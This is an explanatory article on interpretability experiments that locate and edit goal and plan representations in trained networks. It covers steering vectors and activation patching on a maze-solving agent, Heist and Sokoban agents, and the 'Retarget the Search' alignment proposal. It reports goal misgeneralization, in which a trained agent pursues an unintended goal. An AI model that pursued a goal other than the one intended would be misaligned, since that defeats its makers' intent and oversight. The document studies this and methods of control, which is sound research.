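# Experiments that edit plans and goals inside trained neural networks

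## What it means to edit a plan or goal inside a network

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its behaviour through training instead of following hand-written rules. In some trained networks, the numbers computed on the way to an answer include a record of where the network is heading or what it will do several steps later. Researchers have found such records in a network that moves a mouse through mazes, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and language models that write rhyming couplets. They then changed the records while the networks were running to see whether their behaviour would change too.

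A network's *weights* are multipliers that are fixed by training and stay the same whatever the input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The computation runs through a series of stages, or *layers*, and each layer uses weights to compute its activations from those of the layer before. In a network that takes a maze or board as input, each layer's activations form a stack of grids called *channels*, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban agent with an 8-by-8 board and 32 channels in each of its three main layers, so the state of one layer at any moment consists of 2,048 activations. Instead of grids, a language model has a long list of activations at every layer for each *token*, which is a word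 or piece of a word in the text.

A network's *goal* is the outcome its behaviour aims at, such as reaching a certain square. A *plan* is an internal record of future actions or outputs that the network uses when it acts. Changing the goal leaves the network to find its own way to a new target, while changing the plan can alter the route without changing the target. A record must affect what the network does to count as a plan. Bush and colleagues likewise say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's next ten moves would fail the last requirement if the agent would have made the same moves without it.

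### Why reading a plan is weaker evidence than changing it

Researchers usually look for a record by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. A linear probe has a list of numbers w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies each list with the activations g, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score, l_k = w_k·g, then predicts the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the activations at one square of the board that the agent will later push a box left off that square, those activations contain information about the future push.

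A probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. It computes three intermediate numbers: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first number recovers i + j perfectly, but replacing that number with any other would not change the answer.

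The same work found this gap in a real network, BERT, a language model from 2018 that had been further trained to judge how one sentence bears logically on another. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping activations between inputs showed that this information affected the verdict at only a few locations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying network internals, describes how "leftover" information from earlier processing can remain in the activations even though no later step uses it.

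Such leftovers would matter less if the properties that probes detect best were also the ones the network relies on most. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by deleting a property from a model's activations and measuring the change in its behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that discarding directions that predict a concept but have no causal effect improved median steering by 29% across four models and reduced detection of the concept by 3%. The direction that best detects a concept is therefore often mediocre for steering. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the technique, describes a number of studies that addressed this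 problem by intervening on the activations themselves, so that they were running experiments instead of only observing correlations.

### The kinds of edit

An *edit* is any deliberate change to activations or weights that alters behaviour without retraining. A toy example shows how the common kinds of edit differ. Suppose a cart runs down a corridor that forks, and a lamp hangs over one branch. Training has rewarded the cart for taking the lit branch. One layer of its network has three activations, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), which are (1, 1, 0) when the lamp is on the right and (−1, −1, 0) when it is on the left. The next layer computes a score, h₁ + 2h₃, and the cart goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

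The second number tracks the lamp just as well as the first, but has zero weight in the score. The third has a large weight but is zero in every ordinary run. Suppose the lamp hangs on the left and an experimenter tries to send the cart right.

| Edit, with the lamp on the left | Resulting activation | Score | Branch taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | left |
| Set h₁ to 3 by hand | (3, −1, 0) | 3 | right |
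| Set h₂ to 3 by hand | (−1, 3, 0) | −1 | left |
| Add 0.5 × (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | undecided |
| Add 1 × (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | right |
| Add 2 × (2, 2, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | right |
| Copy h₁ from a run with the lamp on the right | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | right |

*Setting an activation by hand* is the crudest method, and it requires a good guess about which number to set. Overwriting h₂ has no effect on the cart, even though a probe trained on h₂ would now predict that the cart is about to go right. Setting h₁ to 3 works, but the network never produces that value by itself. Activations unlike any the network normally produces are *off-distribution*, and in a larger network, later layers may not handle them sensibly.

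The next three edits in the table add a *steering vector*, a fixed direction v scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Experimenters often compute v by subtraction. Here it is the activation with the lamp on the right minus the activation with the lamp on the left, (1, 1, 0) − (−1, −1, 0) = (2, 2, 0). At strength α = 0.5 the edit only cancels the old goal, at α = 1 it exactly reproduces the activation of a normal run, and at α = 2 it produces values the network never reaches. The exact match at α = 1 isn't guaranteed outside this toy example, because in practice experimenters compute the vector from one set of situations and add it in others.

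*Activation patching*, also called resampling, replaces activations from one run with those recorded in another, so the new values are ones the network itself produced. The choice of runs determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a language model that process the landmark. If the activations come from an Italian version of the sentence instead, patching locates where the model represents the prompt's language, and may not affect its recall of the city.

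*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting it to zero. Setting h₁ to zero makes the cart's score zero too, so the score favors neither branch. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average value instead, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

All these edits last only as long as the experimenter applies them. *Changing a weight* affects every later run. If someone flipped the weight on h₁ from 1 to −1, the cart would from then on avoid the lamp wherever it hung. The activation edits give the cart a new goal in the sense that they send it to a different branch, but they do so by changing its record of where the lamp is. The cart's tendency to go where that record points is in the weights, which these edits don't change.

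### Can drive, does drive

Adding the steering vector (0, 0, 1) when the lamp is on the left changes the score to −1 + 2 = 1, so the cart goes right every time. This vector changes only the third activation, h₃, but the cart does not keep its goal there, because h₃ is zero in every normal run, whichever side the lamp is on. Patching h₃ from another normal run therefore replaces a zero with a zero, and ablating it also has no effect.

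Adding a vector can show that a site is able to drive behaviour, but testing whether the site normally does so takes patching or ablation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls a direction a "control handle" if the output shifts as α, the scale of the added vector, varies, and it requires further evidence to show that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation.

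Even outside toy models, an edit can produce the intended result without writing directly to the stored state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a model on a task that requires tracking a state from step to step, after locating the places (the "registers") where the model stores that state. A steering vector produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples. From the outputs alone, this could have looked like a rewrite of the stored state. But the vector did not write to the register directly, and its push on the activations was 2.19 times as large as the matching direct write. The work leaves open that later layers convert the push into the stored state, or that the model keeps a second copy elsewhere. Even so, the experimenters could learn little from the success rate about how the edit worked.

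Patching and ablation can also give misleading results. Suppose a network keeps two copies of its plan and either one is enough. Ablating one copy changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use it. If the network instead needs both copies to agree, patching a new plan into just one of them may fail. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these cases as OR gates and AND gates, and recommend a different direction of patching for each. Copying activations from a normal run into a disrupted one tests whether they are *sufficient to restore* the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are *necessary to maintain* it. Neither result implies the other. They also describe backup components that take over when the usual one is disabled. In one case the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation would have shown less than a third of the component's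 real contribution.

Patching only one direction in a site can also create the illusion that the network normally uses that direction. In the cart, patching just the direction (0, 1, 1) from a lamp-right run gives (−1, 0, 1), a score of 1 and a right turn. The direction tracks the lamp through h₂, which doesn't affect the score, and changes the score through h₃, which normally never varies. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses the general form of this illusion. A successful patch is therefore stronger evidence of normal use when it replaces a whole component.

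### How to judge an edit

*Reliability* is the share of cases in which an edit produces the intended behaviour. To measure it, an experimenter must define success beforehand and know how often the unedited network would have behaved the same way. The choice of criterion can noticeably change the result. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that editing the registers directly gave 80% agreement when the next step was checked and 72% when the model ran on to its final answer.

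*Specificity* is the degree to which an edit changes only the intended plan or goal. The basic check is a random-direction control, which applies an equally large change in a random direction to see whether it has the same effect. If it does, the effect came from disturbing the network and is not evidence about the chosen direction. In the cart example, about 42% of random vectors as long as (2, 2, 0) would also send the cart right, which makes the steering vector's perfect record less impressive. (With thousands of activations at a site, a random vector usually has only a small component along any one direction, though it can still disrupt the computation.) Elazar and colleagues used a control of this kind when they deleted properties, removing the same number of directions at random. Beating a random control is not enough to show specificity. A vector meant to move one box in Sokoban might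 beat every random vector and still reroute the other three, so the experimenter also has to check the plans that should not have changed.

*Side effects* are the unintended changes an edit causes, such as lost skill or garbled output. Success on the intended behaviour can hide them, so finding them requires testing behaviour unrelated to the edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) includes such a test when choosing the strength, α, of an edit to a language model. It first chooses the layer from behavioural results, then chooses the α that gives the largest intended shift while the model's other capabilities stay within a stated limit. It fixes both before the final test so that an experimenter can't keep adjusting α until the test cases happen to look good.

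### Evidence and control

One reason to make such edits is to learn how a network works. If someone alters a network's supposed plan and the network carries out the altered version, the claim that it plans is much harder to dismiss. The other reason is to control what a network does. If people could find where a network stores its goal, they might be able to change that goal without retraining the network.

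The most ambitious version of that hope is a proposal by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggested finding the network's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, finding the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, and then making that concept the goal of the search. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". This is easy with an explicit planning module, such as a route-finder that takes a target square as its input, but harder in a trained network, where nobody has labelled the input.

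Wentworth's method assumes that the network has a usable concept of the desired target, such as what its user intends. He based this assumption on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, roughly the claim that the world's structure favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at them. The method also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network that can accept many different goals. He argued that if both assumptions hold, the method would eliminate the *inner alignment* problem, the risk that a network ends up pursuing something other than the objective its makers intended. The problem of choosing the right objective would remain. He also thought the method too fragile to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and expected that people would need to repeat the retargeting throughout training.

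Wentworth granted that either assumption could fail. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the textbook examples, and that researchers have little idea which ones networks learn, so it is hard to know what to look for. Retargeting the search is still the last step of Wentworth's programme in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), though most of the effort goes into understanding abstraction first.

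The sharpest disagreement came in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people worry about would contain a retargetable search. He argued that a network that considers ten plans and picks the best has done most of its work in coming up with those ten, and that changing the goal at the selection stage leaves that work unchanged. Wentworth answered that the shortcuts that make search efficient tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in finding a path between any two points of a maze. Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever holds, its specialised knowledge of how to win would become useless, including its entire table of solved endgames.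 A maze is a very favourable test of Wentworth's claim, since the same walls and distances apply to every target square.

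## Redirecting a maze-solving network by editing its record of the goal

The maze network comes from an experiment in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese in randomly generated mazes. In one version, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward during training, so training had not favoured the goal the researchers intended. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it for an unintended goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*.

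The team trained 15 such networks, each with a different size of corner region for the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the one trained with cheese placed at random in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. This network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes range from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 squares and contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares.

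### Two goals in one network

To earn the reward in this network's training, the mouse had to find the cheese within the top-right corner region, so reaching the region was not enough. After training, when the cheese is placed anywhere in the maze, the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. In a few, it goes to neither and stops somewhere along the right-hand side.

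Mini and colleagues asked whether the mouse's choice is predictable. They collected runs in 5,239 mazes with a *decision square*, the fork where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was close to the top-right corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The last effect is odd because straight-line distance doesn't change how long the walk takes, so an efficient route-finder would ignore it.

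These habits limit what any edit of the cheese's recorded position could achieve. If the mouse often ignores real cheese in the bottom right of the maze, an edit that perfectly imitates cheese there should fail about as often.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues worked on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around a maze, looked at the channels, and picked out 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese. Channel 55 was the clearest example, with positive values around the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere.

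The match between the channels' activity and the cheese's position is only a correlation, which a probe could also find. In an early ablation, setting all of channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened the pull of the cheese and left the rest of the mouse's behaviour unchanged, which suggested that the channel affects what the mouse does. The main test was activation patching. The experimenters ran the network on a second maze with different walls, recorded the 11 channels, and copied them into a run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, patching from a maze with its cheese in the same place should leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged, while patching from a maze with its cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

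They did this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour by representing where the cheese is. The 40% is harder to interpret, because even a complete transfer of the cheese's position would not change every decision. The new position may lie down the same branch of the fork, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore cheese there. Since some decisions changed even when the cheese was in the same place, either the channels also carry something else that affects behaviour, or copying them in from another maze itself disrupts the network.

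A second version of the test, run in 30 mazes, measured how much patching changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares. As a control, the experimenters repeated the measurement with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place in both mazes | Cheese in a random place in the second maze |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
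| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should, but about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) is there even when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues concede that the position matters less than they would expect if the channels recorded only that. They suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions, which would raise both figures. They also note that an average over the whole maze can't distinguish many tiny changes from one large change at the fork. The 200-maze test is more informative because it covers only the fork.

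### Setting the target by hand

In the simplest edit, the experimenters let the network process the picture of the maze as far as the middle layer, changed one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the later layers compute the action probabilities as usual. They chose which activation to change by scaling the channel's 16-by-16 grid of activations up to the 25-by-25 maze, so each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares wide. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and walked to the area that matched the edited activation.

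Channel 55 usually marks real cheese with values of around 0.6, so the edit's value of +5.5 is about nine times as strong and far outside the normal range. The experimenters used the larger value because it worked better, and they tuned it by hand on one maze. The edit also leaves the existing record of the cheese in place, so it is closer to adding a second piece of cheese than to moving the first. In a variant, they replaced the whole channel with a constant −0.2 except at the target. The mouse followed the new target about as well as before, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less.

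They also tried an edit to all 11 channels at once, setting one activation in each to +1.0. To compare the edits they needed a score that works for targets at any distance. The probability of walking straight to a square shrinks with every extra step, so distant squares would look bad even if the mouse was equally sure of every move. They therefore used the *normalized path probability*:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

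Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the target, and each p is the probability the network gives to the correct move at one step. The score P is the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the network gives the correct move a probability of 0.8 at every step, P is 0.8 whether the path has 5 steps or 50.

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695, averaged over every open square as the target. For a target ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse walks straight there with probability 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. A score of 0.695 doubles that chance to 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, which is still very low.

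Neither percentage is the experiment's success rate, because the reported scores are averages over squares, and very different outcomes can produce the same average. Suppose every target is ten steps away, and half of them score 0.95 while the other half score 0.344. The average is still 0.647, but the mouse walks straight to the easy targets 60% of the time and almost never to the hard ones, so its overall success rate is about 30% instead of 1.3%.

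The score also counts only the direct walk. A mouse that steps forward with probability 0.65 and otherwise stays put will eventually reach its target, but its chance of taking ten steps without pausing is again about 1.3%. A mouse may also take a wrong turn, come back and still arrive. The score is useful for comparing edits, but it does not measure how often the mouse reaches the target, which is what someone trying to control it would want to know.

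#### The comparison with no edit

An unedited mouse heading for the top-right corner passes through many squares that could serve as targets, and it would score well on all of them. Mini and colleagues therefore computed the same score for the unmodified network. They show this baseline as a map of one maze, coloured square by square, but give no average to compare with 0.647 and 0.695, so we can't tell from those two figures alone how much of the score comes from the edit.

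The scores fell with distance from the mouse's default route, the path from the start to the top-right corner, which the researchers call the top-right path. When they edited the seven channels they found most effective, the score was about 0.9 for targets on that path, fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it, and then levelled off at around 0.2. The unedited score also falls with distance, so they divided the edited score by it. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helps even for remote squares, but there it raises a tiny probability only slightly.

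The researchers removed the cheese from the maze for these measurements to reduce the variance. This also made the task easier, because the edited target competed only with the mouse's tendency to head for the corner. The cases in which the mouse walks past visible cheese are individual examples that the averages don't include.

#### Squares that resist

No edit could get the mouse to some squares. The further a target lies from the top-right path, the more often the mouse goes to the corner instead, and in some mazes the edit did not change the mouse's most likely route. Asked about the largest mazes, one member of the team guessed that edits to the 11 channels would succeed about half the time for the top-left corner and about 14% of the time for the bottom right. This was an informed guess made without running the numbers, but the team has offered nothing closer to an arrival rate.

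Patching had the same limitation. When the experimenters copied in the activations of the 11 channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went towards the top right corner instead. Those activations came from a real run, so the crude value of +5.5 can't fully explain the failure. It seems to reflect the network's usual tendency to ignore cheese far from that corner.

The average score falls as mazes get larger, yet Turner, a member of the same team, remarks in the post *Maze-solving agents* that the mouse tends to be harder to redirect in small mazes. These could both be true, because every square in a small maze is close to the default route, so scores are high with or without an edit and there is less room for an edit to change anything.

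Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also has circuits for tracking cheese outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, and it would also help explain why patching those channels left most decisions unchanged. But the comparison doesn't prove it, because overwriting a single number poorly reproduces what those channels contain when cheese really is there. A fairer test would patch in all 11 channels from a run with cheese on the target square and compare the scores. If real cheese still worked better, the rest of its effect would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

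Real cheese did not draw the mouse to every location either. The network has only a record of the cheese's position to edit, and that record attracts the mouse strongly in some places and weakly in others. It has no explicit route-finder, which would go to any square it could reach.

### The cheese vector

The team's first edit was a steering vector, and they found channel 55 by looking at which channels it affected. Write A(m, c, x) for the activations of the middle layer when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x. Let s be the mouse's starting square, and let ∅ stand for "no cheese". The *cheese vector* is the difference that the cheese makes at the start:

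v_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

The experimenters then added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, at every step of the mouse's walk. With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector. At the start, this gives exactly the activations of a maze with no cheese, but that match is uninformative because it follows from algebra. After the first move, the activations are different, so a vector computed at the start may not cancel the effect of the cheese.

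Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of that turn fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and most of the difference went to the turn towards the corner. As a control, they added random numbers of a similar size instead, and in the example they show, the mouse's movements became incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector therefore had a more specific effect than disrupting the network.

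Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese. In some mazes, the mouse then behaved just as it did when the same maze had no cheese. In at least one other maze the two behaviors differed, so hiding the cheese is a good approximation but not a complete description. The vector's transfer between mazes fits this reading. A vector computed in one maze worked in another with quite different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, but did nothing if the cheese was further away. A vector that reduced the pull of cheese in general would not depend on where the cheese was.

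Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks in the set, having predicted with 80% confidence that it would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on nearly all of them. One exception was the network trained with the cheese in one fixed square, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so has nothing to subtract. The other was the network trained on a 2-by-2 region, which rarely goes out of its way for cheese and gave an ambiguous result. Turner chose the layer by trial and error, subtracting the vector at every available layer of the original network and keeping the one where something interesting happened, so the result does not mean that the method works at every layer.

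### The top-right vector

A second vector acts on the other goal. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path all the way to the extreme corner. Turner took a maze, altered it so that the highest reachable square on the right was further up, and subtracted the activations for the original from those for the altered maze. If m⁺ is the altered layout, the *top-right vector* is

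v_corner = A(m⁺, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

(The formula printed in the body of the paper by Mini and colleagues has the two mazes the other way round and leaves the cheese out of the altered one. The caption to their illustration has the order given here, and Turner's post says that the cheese stays where it was.)

Adding this vector raised the probability of turning towards the corner at the decision squares of the same 100 mazes. In mazes where the mouse would normally stop short, it now went all the way up. The vector also transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector did. One computed in a single maze worked in several others, though in one of them the mouse seemed to follow a rule of going up and then right, and didn't quite reach the corner. Vectors from small mazes had a stranger effect in large ones, where the mouse navigated competently to a spot near the middle. This might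 be because a small maze is surrounded by a border of solid wall in the network's input image, which puts its corner closer to the middle of the image.

The two vectors can also work together. When Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This surprised them because training had not prepared the network for either change, let alone both at once. Their evidence is a handful of illustrated mazes, and in an appendix heading they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere. The two edits are also compatible, since a mouse that ignores the cheese tends to go to the corner anyway. A harder test would combine edits that pull the mouse to different places.

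### Why the vectors work in only one direction

Each vector works with one sign and does almost nothing with the other.

| Vector | Subtracted (α = −1) | Added (α = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | The mouse is much less likely to turn towards the cheese | No effect on the turn towards the cheese |
| Top-right vector | The mouse is no less likely to turn towards the corner | The mouse is more likely to turn towards the corner |

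The team first guessed that the cheese vector measured how strongly cheese motivates the mouse, but adding the vector didn't make the mouse more drawn to cheese. They then guessed that the vector carries the information "there is cheese here". If so, subtracting it hides the cheese from the network, while adding it repeats information the network already has.

A similar explanation fits the top-right vector, although nobody has confirmed it. The vector is the difference made by an open path to the extreme corner. Most mazes have no such path, so adding the vector introduces a signal that was absent, while subtracting it has nothing to remove. A small calculation shows how this could produce the results in the table. Suppose that later layers treat any value of a signal z below 0 as 0 and any value above 1 as 1. Where there is cheese, z = 1. Subtracting 1 gives 0, which is a large change,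 but adding 1 gives 2, which counts as 1 and changes nothing. Where there is no path to the corner, z = 0. Adding 1 gives 1, but subtracting 1 gives −1, which counts as 0 and changes nothing.

The lower limit is realistic, because the network contains many steps that replace negative numbers with zero. The upper limit is more doubtful. In the single-activation edit, a value of +5.5 attracted the mouse better than the 0.6 or so that marks real cheese, which should not happen if values above the usual level had no extra effect. And in the network trained on a 6-by-6 region, adding the cheese vector did make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese in the one maze that Turner reports. He says he doesn't know why the vectors behave as they do.

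Increasing the coefficient α on the top-right steering vector does not always strengthen its effect. Turner suggests adding half the vector for a little extra attraction and one or two times the vector for more. But in his own examples, a larger α strengthened the effect in some mazes and made hardly any difference in others, and when he pushed it far enough the action probabilities became garbage. A result at α = −1 is therefore not evidence about α = +1 or α = −5. Anyone who wants to use the vector for control has to test every setting they intend to use, in situations like those where they will use it.

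A commenter under Turner's post suggested that the top-right vector changes the network's perception of the maze but not its values. In his example, the network scores a destination by how far up and to the right it is, with a bonus of 10 for cheese. Adding the vector would make the network register an open path to the corner, and the corner would then score highest under the same rule. Another reader made the same point about channel 55, saying it could simply be the network's record of where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that he counts changing where the mouse locates its target as changing its motivation. But he agreed that edits to an agent's beliefs would not scale up to reliable control of a more capable agent's behavior.

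Like the edits to the cart, the maze edits change only what the network records about its surroundings. They can move or hide the cheese in that record, or add an imaginary path to the corner, and the mouse then does what it would have done if the maze were really like that. No one has found an activation that would send the mouse to the nearest dead end, for example. That would require giving the network a goal it did not already have, as would Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search.

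### A network with several targets

The original maze has only one object to track. A later study used the game Heist, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researcher trained a smaller network to play it, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, and investigated how the network tracks which object comes next.

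The eleven channels described above were devoted to one object, but this network, which has four objects, mostly doesn't have a separate set of channels for each. When the researcher put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached, the same channels responded to all four, but at different average levels. During an approach, the four curves rose and fell almost in parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. A channel's average level appears to indicate the current target more than which channel is active.

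If so, shifting the level should change the target. The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could take any of them. Without an edit, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. The edit added the same number to every activation in one layer. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. The agent still found its way around the maze, but at extreme settings it more often failed to collect anything. Steering vectors like those used on the cheese network were much less effective.

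This is a better success rate than the maze edits achieved, and it is easier to interpret because it counts which object the agent collects. But this edit only redirects the agent among a few objects it already pursues, while the channel-55 edit is meant to send the mouse to any square in the maze. The shifts that work also follow no obvious order. In the second convolutional layer, a shift of only +0.3 made the agent collect the red key in 75% of cases, whereas in the fourth layer the red key required a large negative shift. The gem was hard to target from most layers, and the best result, 50%, came from editing the first. The researcher found these values by trying many of them, and the theory did not predict which value would produce which object.

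The researcher attributes the choice of target to *spatial gating*, in which strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent has yet to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the beginning of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to all the activations makes them resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key would be gone and the green key would be next. This explains the switch to green, but the researcher could not explain the switch to red after a negative shift.

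A more direct test of spatial gating set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The network often produces zeros by itself, so this edit is not off-distribution in the way that +5.5 is. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever object was there, and 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the marks guide the agent in normal play, but it is better evidence about places than about objects, because the edit made the agent avoid an arm regardless of what was in it.

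The two accounts of how a network chooses its target differ in almost every detail. In the cheese network, a few dedicated channels have high values at the target, and these attract the mouse. In the Heist network, shared channels have strongly negative values over the places still to visit, and removing those values keeps the agent away from those places. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since the cheese channels only have to record where something is, while the Heist network must also record which of several things comes next. But the networks also differ in size and training, and most of the Heist results come from one saved version of one network, so we can't safely conclude that having several targets makes a network share its channels. Someone used to steering the cheese network by moving a patch of positive values would look for the wrong pattern in the Heist network.

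A larger agent in a more complex game was harder to redirect. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes experiments on a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, with 5 million parameters. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The experimenters used probes to look for its intermediate goals and tried to redirect it by editing what they found, with little success. They had more success changing weights. A small amount of extra training, restricted to few parameters, identified small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues.

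## Changing a Sokoban agent's route with directions learned by probes

In the maze experiments, researchers changed the network's destination, and the network found its own route there. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have edited the route itself, so that the agent still solves the level but takes a longer path.

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets on a board with walls. The agent pushes a box one square ahead by stepping onto the box's square. It can't pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall, so a box in a corner stays there and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns rewards for putting boxes on targets and loses a little for every step, which gives it a reason to prefer short routes.

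### An agent that benefits from waiting

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory that it carries from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, updating the memory on every pass. Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 levels, and it solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

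This agent has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Researchers suspected that it plans because of its behavior, especially because it does better when it has to wait. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found that forcing it to stand still for the first six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The board does not change during those steps, so the benefit must come from the extra computation.

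Bush and colleagues built levels to test what the computation might be for. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another target, with a box beside it, is at the entrance, and pushing that box onto the nearby target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. A search that works back from the end of the corridor, a few squares at a time, would produce this pattern. Other processes could also produce it, so the team looked inside the network.

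### What the probes read at each square

They guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The true values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. A probe's input was only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so the probe consisted of five vectors of 32 numbers, one for each value.

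The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored the probes by *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five values. Each F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a post summarising the project, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's direction and above 0.86 for the boxes' at every layer. Probes given the board instead of the agent's memory scored about 0.2 for the agent and 0.25 for the boxes.

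The agent's plan seems to be organised by place rather than by time, more like a map with arrows than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained much larger probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only a little better than probes trained on the board. An experimenter who wants to change the plan therefore has to edit the activations for particular squares.

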